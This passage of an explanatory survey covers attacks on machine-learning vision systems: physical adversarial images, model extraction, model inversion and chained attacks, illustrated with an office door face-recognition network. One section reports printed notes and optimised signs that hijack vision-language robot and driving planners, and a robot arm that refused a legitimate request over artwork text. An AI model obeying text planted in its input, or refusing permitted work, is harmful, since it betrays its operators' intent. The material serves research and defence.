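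### Photographs, masks and deepfakes

A stranger could instead hold up a photograph of employee 212, wear a mask of the employee's face or play a deepfake, a synthetic video of them. These presentation attacks don't require a flaw in the recognition network. A network that labels the photograph "employee 212" has recognised the face correctly, but the system wrongly treats the match as proof that the employee is physically there.

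The two attacks need different defences. A network that recognised faces as well as people do should reject a stranger in patterned glasses, but it would still recognise a good photograph. Stopping the photograph requires a liveness check, which might look for depth or natural movement. Sharif and colleagues note that such checks can largely stop attacks that use masks or pictures taken from social networks. The wearer of adversarial glasses is a live person, so a liveness check alone may not stop them.

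Whether a presentation attack counts as an attack on a visual system depends on whether the system includes only the recognition network or also the door it controls. When someone holds up a photograph of an authorized person, the network correctly identifies the face in the photograph, but the door wrongly unlocks for the person holding it.

### Optimised images and screen-using agents

A vision-language model takes images and text and replies in text. Developers also build agents on these models, using software to turn the reply into a mouse click or a robot's movement. An attacker can then use an image to choose the agent's action as well as a label.

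One way to do this is with an optimised perturbation, a pattern that the attacker computes to exploit how the network processes pixels and that usually means nothing to a person. The other is to write an instruction in plain words and place it where the model will read it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in the material the model is processing and not from its user.

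Optimised images can redirect agents that work from screenshots. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), small image patches on the screen took control of computer-operating agents, including with user requests and screen layouts that the attacker had not prepared for. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Wu and co-authors in which attacks that changed less than 5% of a web page's pixels succeeded 67% of the time against web-browsing agents. In some set-ups, letting the agent reflect or explore several options raised the attack's success rate, because the altered image had more chances to influence the result.

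The effect of an altered image depends on how the page uses it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested an agent on whole tasks across 13 websites, with one altered image at a chosen decision point. The attack worked least well on home-service listings, where thumbnails were often smaller and requests such as finding an experienced babysitter depended more on written details than on appearance.

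A single success rate may also not show at which stage an attack fails. *AgentHijack* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an attack changes the model's text, the action the software extracts from that text, and the action the computer carries out. For example, an altered image might make the model write a harmful command, but the command does not harm the user if the software cannot interpret it.

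### Written instructions in front of robots

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested plain printed notes as attacks. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked vision-language models to plan how a robot arm should place a fruit in the correct basket. Each photograph contained one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless one. Some misleading notes resembled ordinary labels or stated a different sorting rule, while others claimed authority or contradicted the operator.

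Across 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The models only produced plans, which no robot carried out. Newer models have since replaced these three at the frontier, and the wide range of success rates suggests that they should not be applied to other models.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by optimising readable text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised both the words on a sign and its colour, font, size and position. They needed only the target model's answers to queries, not its parameters, and looked for signs that worked across many images of a scene. In simulation, the best success rates were 95.5% for a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% for a driving agent and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the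 time.

Both the wording and the colours of a sign could affect the result. In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the driving agent while someone held up a sign telling it to go ahead. The agent correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, the agent chose to drive on.

The door network can only return 500 scores, so it could not make this kind of mistake. The risk would arise if the company replaced it with an assistant that used the camera picture to decide whether to unlock the door. A visitor could then hold up a note claiming the company had approved the visit.

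### Whether obeying a sign is a failure of perception

If a robot reads a note correctly and then follows it by putting a banana in the wrong basket, the failure seems to lie in deciding whose instructions to follow. A text-only model can make a similar mistake with an instruction in an e-mail.

Samarakoon and colleagues give some evidence for this view. They searched the models' explanations for references to the note and found one in almost every successful attack. But the models also often mentioned the note without following it. Resistance therefore depended on both how often a model detected text in the scene and how often it followed that text. A model that became better at reading but no better at judging which text has authority could be easier to attack. The evidence is indirect, because an explanation may not mention everything that influenced the plan.

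One could reply that perceiving a sign includes recognising what kind of sign it is. A driver who sees the word "stop" in an advertisement does not brake, because they recognise it as an advertisement. The experiment by Burbano and colleagues also shows that changing a sign's colours can matter when the text stays the same. But the colours may have made the text easier to read or made the sign look more official, and only the first effect is clearly a matter of perception.

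Researchers could help separate the two explanations by replacing the picture with an accurate written description of the scene, including the note's exact words and location. If the model still followed the note, better vision would not solve the problem. If it followed the note only in the picture, something about the visual processing would be contributing.

Existing evidence suggests that attacks using plain notes are more likely to work because the model wrongly treats the notes as authoritative than because it misreads them. They still count as attacks on a visual system, because the attacker changes the scene and gets a chosen output. But training a network to resist small pixel changes would not protect it against words it is supposed to read.

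Samarakoon and colleagues tested three other defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking it to check its plan in a separate query, and masking the text before the model receives the image. All three substantially reduced the success rate, but the researchers warn that they may interfere with tasks that require reading labels. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows why a robot cannot ignore all writing. A robot arm controlled by GPT-4o disregarded a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved a toy anyway. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because words in a nearby artwork resembled a warning. Masking all text would have prevented this refusal, but it would also have hidden the warning about wet paint.

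## How one attack prepares another

Most of the physical attacks on cameras began with a model that the researchers could examine freely, either the target itself or a public substitute. An outsider, who can only send queries to the door network, could first copy it, search the copy for weaknesses and then try to exploit them at the door. Extraction, inversion and evasion can therefore be stages of one operation. Combining them helps an attacker only as far as each stage improves the next.

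### Copying a network in order to fool it

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration of this sequence against a remote network. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and returned only labels. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. Their attack then used no knowledge of its architecture, parameters or training data:

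1. The attacker collects a few suitable pictures. The researchers began once with 150 digits from a public test set and once with 100 digits that they wrote on a laptop trackpad.
2. The service labels the pictures, and the attacker trains a substitute on the labels.
3. The attacker makes one altered version of every picture, has the service label the new ones and retrains the substitute on the enlarged collection. This step repeats several times.
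4. The attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and sends the resulting adversarial images to the service.

The third step keeps the number of queries low. If the service gave picture *x* the label *c*, the new picture is

*x*_new = *x* + *λ* · sign(∇ₓ *f̂_c*(*x*)),

where *f̂_c* is the substitute's score for that label and *λ* is 0.1. The change follows the directions in which the substitute's score varies most, so the new labels help it to locate the target's decision boundaries. Querying random noise instead did not work, and substitutes trained that way learned nothing useful.

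Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400 (100 × 2⁶) and 150 into 9,600.

| Starting pictures | Pictures after six rounds | Accuracy of the substitute | Adversarial images that the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 test digits | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The changes were large. On a scale from 0 to 1, they reached 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 that is common for photographs. The target would have misclassified about 5% of the digits even without an attack. The attacker also had little control over which wrong label the target gave, since it labelled most of the heavily altered digits as 4 or 8.

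The same approach worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries and a logistic regression as the substitute, the researchers produced images that Amazon's model misclassified in 96.19% of cases and Google's in 88.94%. At the price assumed for the door service, 800 queries would cost 80 cents. Amazon's model was easy to attack because it was also a logistic regression.

### Why adversarial images transfer, and when they don't

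A substitute that misread a third of all digits was good enough to prepare this attack, though it would be useless as a product. In a second experiment by Papernot and colleagues, on road signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced adversarial images that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%. Transfer depends less on accuracy than on whether the gradients of the substitute and the target point in similar directions, and the researchers found that these gradients were correlated.

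A simple calculation shows why a weak correlation may be enough. Suppose that all the entries in the target's gradient have the same size *m*, and that the substitute's gradient has the right sign for a share *q* of them. A step of size *ε* along the substitute's signs then changes the target's score by about

*ε* · *m* · *n* · (2*q* − 1),

where *n* is the number of values in the picture. With *ε* = 8/255, *m* = 0.001 and *n* = 150,528, perfect agreement raises the score by 4.7. If only 55% of the signs agree, the score still rises by 0.47, about 40 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

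The substitute and the target don't have to be the same kind of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended transfer attacks to pairs that included decision trees and support vector machines. The substitute's design can still matter. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues compared nine substitute architectures against one digit-recognition network, between 43% and 76% of the adversarial images transferred, and the highest rate came from the architecture that matched the target's.

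It is harder to say how much a better substitute model would help. Oliynyk and colleagues note that many papers on this kind of attack report only transferability, not the substitute's accuracy and fidelity.

Transfer often fails when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. The survey *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) listed this as a weakness of substitute-based attacks, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues still found it in their 2026 tests on AI assistants. A likely reason is that the same changes to a face image can lower two models' scores for employee 7, even when each model needs different changes to raise its score for employee 212.

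Networks trained to resist adversarial images are also hard to attack, even with a robust substitute, as in *RobustBlack*. In commercial products, the attacker may also have to deal with unknown software around the network, such as the sign memory in some of the production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested.

### Copying a network in order to invert it

An attacker can also use extraction to prepare for inversion. When a service returns only names, the attacker can't search for inputs that raise a confidence score. LOKT, the method in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, trains substitute models on the names and then runs a white-box inversion attack on those models.

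The obvious way to build the substitute is to send public photographs to the door network and train on its outputs. But few of the strangers in those photographs resemble certain employees, so the network rarely outputs those employees' names and the substitute hardly learns to recognize them. On a face network for 1,000 celebrities, inverting a substitute built this way gave an attack accuracy of 5.87%. Adding altered copies of the rarer examples to balance the data raised this only to 9.60%.

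LOKT instead trains an image generator together with the substitute. The generator *G* takes a random code *z* and a requested identity *y* and produces a face. The target network names the face, and this name, *ỹ*, may differ from *y*. The substitute *C* then learns from the target's answer, while the generator learns from the substitute:

- the substitute lowers −log *C_ỹ*(*G*(*z*, *y*)), so that it gives the face the same name as the target;
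- the generator lowers −log *C_y*(*G*(*z*, *y*)), plus a term for realism, so that its faces receive the requested name.

As training continues, the generator gets better at producing faces for every name, including those that public photographs rarely match. With the same inversion method, attack accuracy rose from 5.87% to 42.07%. A stronger inversion method and three more substitutes raised it to 93.93%.

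Even a substitute trained only on names can guide a search for high confidence. According to the paper, this works because networks learn simple, general patterns first. The substitute therefore becomes confident first about faces that are typical of a person, and the target also tends to be confident about those.

The paper compares LOKT with the earlier attack by Kahla and co-authors, which searches the target directly. BiDO and MID are training methods meant to make a network resist inversion. Each row uses different networks, so results can only be compared fairly within a row.

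| Target | Direct search | Queries | LOKT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 73.93% | 17.98 million | 93.93% | 12.66 million |
| Network with BiDO | 37.40% | 18.39 million | 60.73% | 12.66 million |
| Network with MID | 39.20% | 18.25 million | 60.33% | 12.66 million |

Here the indirect route used fewer resources and was more accurate. When the public photographs came from a collection with a different style, both attacks were less accurate on the undefended network, but LOKT still reached 62%, compared with 43% for the other attack.

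The saving depends on how many faces the attacker wants to reconstruct. LOKT sends all its queries before inversion begins, so additional employees require no more queries. Direct search needs new queries for every person, but it might be cheaper for an attacker who wants only employee 212. At the door service's price, LOKT's queries would cost about $12,700.

### Using inversion to copy, and adversarial images to invert

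Model inversion can also prepare model extraction. A copy learns best from pictures that resemble the target's training data, which an attacker usually lacks. In 2021, Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *INVERSENET*, tried using reconstructed pictures instead. Their attack trains a first copy on the target's labels for a varied selection of public pictures. It then measures how much each public picture must change before the copy gives it another label. The attacker sends the target the pictures that need the largest changes, which are those far from a decision boundary.

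The attacker uses their answers to train a decoder, which turns a label back into a picture. For a target with five classes, the input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives an average picture of the second class. The attacker crops, rotates and blurs such pictures to make more, has the target label them and retrains the substitute on them.

Copies made with 10,000 label-only queries agreed with their targets on 93.2% of test pictures of digits, 86.1% of road signs and 75.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. A copy of a commercial Alibaba service that screens images for pornography reached 80.53% agreement after 5,000 queries. The attack did better than three earlier ones at every query budget the researchers tried.

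Gong and colleagues attribute this lead to the reconstructed pictures, but their tests give only limited support for that. Leaving out the queries with reconstructed pictures lowered agreement by only about 2%, and increasing them from 1,000 to 4,000 made almost no difference. Sending more public pictures helped much more. They also used some of those pictures to train the decoder, so inversion may have contributed indirectly, but choosing ordinary pictures carefully could explain much of the gain.

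Adversarial images can improve a decoder as well. In inversion, the usual decoder learns to minimise the average squared difference between each original picture and its reconstruction. The results may look right to people, yet by one measurement other classifiers assigned fewer than 2% of them to the intended person. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, explain this by what the squared difference rewards. If the decoder has learned only the general distribution of *K* pixel values with standard deviation *σ*, its expected error on them is

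2*Kσ*².

If the background varies three times as much as the features that identify a face, each background pixel contributes nine times as much squared error, so the decoder learns to get the background right first.

Zhou and colleagues change the training in two ways. First, they add a penalty when a classifier does not identify the reconstruction as the original person. The attacker cannot compute gradients through the target, so they use a substitute trained on the same queries to compute them. Second, they query the target to make adversarial versions of the public photographs, and train the decoder on these along with the target's mistaken scores. The training data then includes pairs of nearly identical pictures with very different scores, which forces the decoder to learn the small details that determine identity.

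The target model has no correct name for the strangers in public photographs, so it is unclear what would count as a mistake. The researchers use the few highest-scoring names as a stand-in for the correct one, and they count an altered picture as adversarial once none of those names is still among the highest. They report a large improvement in attack accuracy, and some improvement even without extra queries. Their method uses extraction and evasion techniques to carry out an inversion, and they suggest that an attacker could use the resulting picture to get past a face-recognition system.

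### Combining attacks that leave the target closed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, tested combinations of attacks more systematically, though without inversion or extraction. In their main example, adversarial images assist membership inference. Images from the training data tend to need larger changes before the network misclassifies them. The attacker measures how large a change each image needs and uses this, along with the network's scores, to judge whether the image was in the training data.

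The accuracy of black-box membership inference on a CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.664 to 0.851, where guessing would give 0.5. The network was 89.6% accurate on its training images but only 67.7% accurate on new ones. A network with a smaller gap would probably leak less.

Accuracy can hide how often the attack mistakes other pictures for training pictures, so Liu and colleagues also measured the share of training pictures it identifies when it may make this mistake on only one in 1,000 other pictures. On a network for photographs of places, this share rose from 0.1% to 49%. In that test, the attacker had white-box access and already held part of the training data.

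Another large gain is weaker evidence for combining attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, attribute inference improved from 0.500 to 0.894 when property inference first estimated how common the hidden attribute was in the training data. But attribute inference alone had done no better than guessing, because the attack's own training data was unbalanced. On a network with a different architecture, it reached 0.911 alone and 0.929 with property inference.

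### Whether extraction only changes the attacker's access

Liu and colleagues deliberately left out model extraction. They argue that stealing a model changes the attacker's access from black-box to white-box instead of combining two attacks. They accept that this change can make many attacks more successful.

The argument holds when the attacker recovers the door network's weights exactly. The attacker can then run any white-box attack on the network, and the value of access is how much better that attack does than a black-box one.

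An attack prepared on a trained copy works less well on the target, because full access to the copy is not full access to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a digit network to resist changes of up to 0.15 and attacked it with changes of up to 0.3. Adversarial images made on a copy fooled that copy 94.91% of the time and the target 38.54% of the time, while images made with full access to the target fooled it only 10.12% of the time. The copy was a poor replica, but it was more useful for this attack than the target itself because the training had hidden the target's useful gradients without removing the weakness, while the copy still had gradients that an attacker could follow.

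Excluding extraction also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' scheme, which divides an attack into preparation, execution and evaluation. In that scheme, training a surrogate model is part of preparation, and extraction is an example of execution. Leaving extraction out is a reasonable way to limit one study, but a company reviewing its door system should include it.

### A chain of four stages

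Wang and Luan sort attacks into four categories by their direction between data and models. They ran one attack from each category in turn, using PathMNIST, a public set of medical images with nine classes.

| Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Removing watermarks from the training images | Detection of the most reliable watermark fell from 100% to between 0% and 24.75% |
| Adding 50 poisoned training images | The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.64% to 85.72% |
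| Extracting the poisoned classifier | The copies were 34.69% accurate with confidence scores and 36.32% with labels only |
| Inverting a model and training another on the reconstructions | The new model was 20.18% accurate |

The experiment shows that an attacker can run the four attacks one after another on the same task, but not that any of them helped the next. The tables don't compare any attack's results with and without the stage before it.

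Several figures should also be read with caution. The poisoning method is meant to change the model's answer for one chosen picture while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. The table reports only overall accuracy, which fell by about eight points, so it does not show whether the answer for a chosen picture changed. The extraction figures differ between the text (37.06% and 40.15%) and the table (34.69% and 36.32%).

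Whichever pair is right, the copies were far less accurate than the target, which scored 85.72%. The attacker had queried the target with everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image. This mismatch probably explains much of the gap, since Wang and Luan's comparison of published attacks includes copies of CIFAR-10 networks that came within one or two percentage points of their targets. Wang and Luan report only accuracy, so the copies' fidelity is unknown.

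The last stage appears to invert the label-only copy. The table lists the inverted model's accuracy as 36.32%, the same as the copy's, although the caption refers to the victim model. Random guessing among nine classes would be about 11% accurate, so the final accuracy of 20.18% suggests that the reconstructions carried a little information about the classes. Without a test that inverts the original classifier directly, it is unknown whether copying it first helped.

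### When a chain costs less than a direct attack

The main cost of a copy comes at the start. Suppose that building it takes *Q* queries and that each adversarial image made on it then fools the target with probability *t*. A direct attack takes *q* queries per image and succeeds with probability *s*. Ignoring the cost of computation, the copy is cheaper per successful image once the attacker wants more than

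*N* = *Q s* / (*q t*)

images. Take the trackpad experiment, with *Q* = 6,400 and *t* = 0.79, and suppose that a direct attack always succeeds. If it has only labels and needs 2,000 queries per image, the copy pays off from the fifth image. If it has confidence scores and needs 50 queries, the copy pays off only after about 160 images.

A stranger who wants to impersonate one employee needs only one image, so attacking the network directly would usually take fewer queries than building a copy first. It also avoids the problem that targeted attacks transfer poorly from a copy to the original. But an attacker at a real door may care more about going unnoticed than about the number of queries. With a copy, the stranger can test thousands of patterned glasses at home and appear in front of the camera once. The stranger may have made the queries for the copy months earlier, though the copy may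 be out of date if the company has since retrained the network.

Adding a third attack seems to improve accuracy only slightly. Liu and colleagues used adversarial images to improve property inference, which in turn assisted attribute inference, and accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.894 to 0.901. A similar extension of membership inference raised its accuracy from 0.647 to 0.652 on a network for photographs of places.

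### Whether blocking one step protects the rest

Preventing a copy stops any attack that depends on it, but common ways to hinder copying are easy to get around. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* points out that distorting the confidence scores without changing the top answer does not stop label-only extraction. Wang and Luan list results for a defence named QUEEN, which reduced the accuracy of a simple copy of a CIFAR-10 network from 87.32% to 10%, the level of guessing. A copy made by an attack designed to undo such distortions still reached 84.24%.

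Defences that detect suspicious queries have a similar weakness. PRADA, which examines the distances between a customer's queries, easily detected the synthetic pictures that Papernot, Jha and colleagues used. It missed InverseNet, whose mixture of public and reconstructed pictures looked more like normal use.

A strict limit on queries would stop some attack chains but not others. If the door service accepted 1,000 pictures a day in total, LOKT's 12.66 million queries would take almost 35 years, while the trackpad experiment's 6,400 would take less than a week.

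Protecting the last step covers more routes, because an attacker has to get through it with or without a copy of the network. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a digit network to resist changes of up to 0.3, images made on a copy fooled it only 1.31% of the time with changes up to that limit, and 10.30% of the time with changes of up to 0.4. This defense does not protect the company's photographs or its ownership of the network.

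Differential privacy had mixed effects in the tests by Liu and colleagues. It lowered the score of plain membership inference on CIFAR-10 to 0.529, close to guessing, but adding adversarial images brought the score back up to 0.659. For property inference on the same data, the combined attack scored lower than the single attack, with 0.610 against 0.890 in one setting. The protected networks classified at most 46% of new pictures correctly, so the results may not apply to a network that a company would deploy.

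A defence against one attack can help another attack. Wang and Luan cite evidence that adversarial training may make a network easier to extract. They recommend testing defences against several attacks at once or in sequence, with at least one attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

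## Model inversion and adversarial robustness

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered images, may make the network easier to invert. Model inversion and adversarial attacks are linked because both involve solving nearly the same problem.

### Two searches along one gradient

Suppose an attacker with white-box access wants the door network to answer "employee 212". Both attacks lower the loss *L* = −log *p_t*, where *t* is that label. In a targeted attack with an altered image, a stranger starts from their own photograph and repeats the step

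*x* ← Π( *x* − *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*) ).

In inversion, the attacker starts from a random generated face *x* = *G*(*z*) and adjusts the code *z*. For small steps, this changes the picture by approximately

*x* ← *x* − *η* · *J Jᵀ* ∇ₓ*L*,

where *η* is the step size and *J* records how the picture responds to each entry of *z*. Both steps use the same input gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, but restrict it differently. The projection Π keeps the picture within *ε* of the stranger's photograph, while *J Jᵀ* keeps only changes that lead from one generated face to another.

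The altered photograph should still look like the stranger, whereas the reconstruction should look like employee 212. An inversion attempt that produces an adversarial example has therefore failed, although such an image would suit the stranger.

### Robust and non-robust features

Whether the search ends in a face or in meaningless patterns depends partly on what the network has learned to look for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

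E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robustly useful if a correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

E[ min over allowed *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

A non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label, but a small change to the input can remove or reverse that correlation. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 and matches the label for 90% of pictures has a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can shift its value by at most 0.3, a correlation of at least 0.5 remains and the feature is robust. If a tiny change to the pixels can shift its value by 2, the correlation can fall to −1.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Both features have the same correlation on unaltered pictures, so ordinary training rewards them equally.

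To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the whole collection would look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested the network on unaltered pictures with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. Guessing would give 10%. Under the fixed rule, the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from patterns that people don't notice.

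This also helps explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, since different networks can learn the same non-robust features. But it doesn't account for every adversarial image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights rather than features of the data.

### Why a robust network's gradient looks like a face

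Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which two classes form clouds of points around the averages *μ* and −*μ*, with the same covariance *Σ*. The gradient of the best classifier points along *Σ*⁻¹*μ*. Dividing by the variance gives a large weight to any feature that barely varies within a class, even if it differs very little between classes. Adversarial training has the effect of replacing *Σ* with a larger covariance,

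*Σᵣ* = ½*Σ* + (1/*λ*)*I* + √( *Σ*/*λ* + *Σ*²/4 ),

where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* depends on the size of the allowed change.

Suppose a visible feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, while a faint one has an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 20, so the gradient points almost entirely along the faint feature. Adversarial training with *λ* = 1 raises the learned variances to about 2.62 and 1.11, which changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.18. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages rises from 0.24 to 0.97. In a face recognition network, following this gradient would move a picture towards the visible features of the chosen person.

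The gradients of real networks, which are more complex, show a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients that PPA, the standard attack on high-resolution face networks, obtained from networks trained in different ways. The gradients from adversarially trained networks showed the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face most clearly.

Model inversion seems to work better, up to a point, when the target network's gradients lie closer to the manifold of realistic images. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng and co-authors fine-tuned a face recognition network to increase this alignment. As the alignment score rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, even though the network became less accurate at its own task. When they raised the score further, to 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 69.7%, perhaps because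 the network had lost too much of its ability to tell people apart.

### Easier inversion after adversarial training

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues found in *Robust or Private?* (2019) that adversarial training made model inversion easier. They trained two ordinary networks and one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Their simplest attack was nearly the same as projected gradient descent, but it started from a plain grey image and had no limit on how much it could change that image.

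The ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one classified the image as a bird after 3 steps, while the robust network took 1,136. The faster search gave a worse picture because it had found a nearby adversarial example. The ordinary network's final raw score for its "bird" was 150, although real training pictures averaged 11. The robust network produced clearer pictures, each focused on a single animal or object. The ordinary network gave the robust network's bird a score of 21, still above the training average. It could therefore recognise a realistic bird, but its own search had found adversarial examples with higher scores instead.

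The study included only one robust network, and a picture of a typical bird does not compromise anyone's privacy. The average distance from a reconstruction to the most similar training image was 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 for the comparable ordinary one. The robust network's reconstructions were therefore closer to the training data, but they were not copies, so the evidence does not fully support the claim by Mejia and colleagues that their attacks can reconstruct training images directly.

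The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training also makes membership inference easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that all six robust training methods it tested increased the risk. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proved that in a simple setting adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the allowed input change and the amount of training data. According to *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022), greater robustness among adversarially trained networks does not necessarily mean more leakage.

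### What inversion defences were supposed to do

Most defences against inversion started from the idea that a network leaks its training images because its internal values depend on them too closely. MID, from *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020), penalises the information that a prediction carries about the input. BiDO, from *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022), weakens the dependency between the input and the network's inner layers while strengthening the dependency between those layers and the label. TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public data and uses the private images to adjust only its later layers.

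Other defences interfere with the attacker's search. One of them, negative label smoothing (NegLS), changes the scores the network learns to give. Ordinary label smoothing trains the network to give slightly less than full confidence to the right person and spread the rest over everyone else. Struppek and Hintersdorf (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that this increases leakage and that smoothing by a negative amount reduces it.

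Trap-MID trains the network to respond to hidden patterns, or triggers, so that an attacker's search finds a trigger instead of a face. This defense works much better against some attacks than others. One version in *Trap-MID* (2024) limited the attack accuracy of GMI, the original generative attack, to 0.04%, but a later attack reached 41.54%.

### Three tests of the dependency explanation

In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer tested whether the first group of defences works for the stated reason. They measured dependency with HSIC, the measure that BiDO itself penalises:

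HSIC(*X*, *Z*) = ‖ E[*φ*(*X*)*ψ*(*Z*)ᵀ] − E[*φ*(*X*)] E[*ψ*(*Z*)]ᵀ ‖².

Here *X* is the input, *Z* is the output of an inner layer, and *φ* and *ψ* are transformations that let the formula detect curved as well as straight-line relationships. The result is zero if *X* and *Z* are independent. The table gives values for a network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of actors.

| Network | Attack accuracy | HSIC at four successive layers |
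|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| MID | 39.1% | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| BiDO, retuned to lower HSIC | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

TL-DMI gave the best protection without lowering HSIC. When the researchers retuned BiDO so that it did lower HSIC in the first three layers, the network leaked slightly more. These results are good evidence against BiDO's explanation but weaker evidence against MID's, because MID penalises a different quantity and did lower HSIC in the last layer.

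For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each picture. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on new pictures. Its reconstructions had an average distance of 1.249 from the nearest real photograph of the target, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary network. It therefore leaked less than the ordinary network, although it should have leaked the most if memorisation caused leakage.

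However, shuffling the labels also leaves this attack with no single face to recover, because the pictures labelled "employee 212" can then show many different people. The test shows that memorisation alone does not expose people to generative inversion, but another kind of attack might still recover the memorised pictures.

In the third test, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training picture before training. The network was still 91.0% accurate on new pictures, and the attack identified the right person in 59.2% of reconstructions. For comparison, they trained an undefended network on whole pictures and stopped early so that its accuracy was about the same. The attack identified the right person in 63.4% of reconstructions from that network.

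The remaining pixels, about one in 45, were evidently enough to tell the actors apart, and the generator could supply the rest of a plausible face. Under some mathematical privacy guarantees, the deleted pixels would count as perfectly protected. But those guarantees hold only for attackers whose estimates are unbiased, so they don't cover an attacker who already knows what faces look like.

### Training towards non-robust features

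Torp and colleagues propose that these defences work by making a network rely more on non-robust features, which help it to classify faces but don't look like anything to a person. If so, networks that leak less should also be easier to fool. When changes to the image were limited to the usual 8/255, almost every network had a robust accuracy of 0%, so the researchers used much smaller limits of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.0005, the undefended FaceScrub network in the table had an accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 77.0% for the network defended with MID and 0% for the one defended with TL-DMI.

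They then predicted each network's attack accuracy from its ordinary accuracy and its robust accuracy at the three limits. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.952, where 1 would be perfect. But the analysis used four predictors and only 18 networks, so a close fit is less impressive than it would be with more data.

A better test is to change the features deliberately. Anti-adversarial training minimises

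the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *λ* · min over allowed *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y′*) ], with *y′* ≠ *y*.

For each photograph, say of employee 7, the procedure picks another employee at random, say employee 212, and finds a small change to the photograph that pushes the network's prediction towards employee 212. Anti-adversarial training then trains the network to classify the altered photograph as employee 212, as in the mislabelled dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, whereas adversarial training would train it to keep classifying the photograph as employee 7. The first term of the formula keeps the network accurate on unaltered photographs.

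Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, using the new training method on five chosen at random. Average attack accuracy was 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against those trained with the new method. Because the assignment was random, the method must have caused the drop. Non-robust features may not be the whole reason, since the method could also have disrupted the attacker's search in some other way.

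The effect may also depend on the setting. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 20.7% after anti-adversarial training on FaceScrub. With a different architecture and CelebA photographs, it was 56.4%, not far below the 65.1% for an undefended network.

### Defences under a better attack

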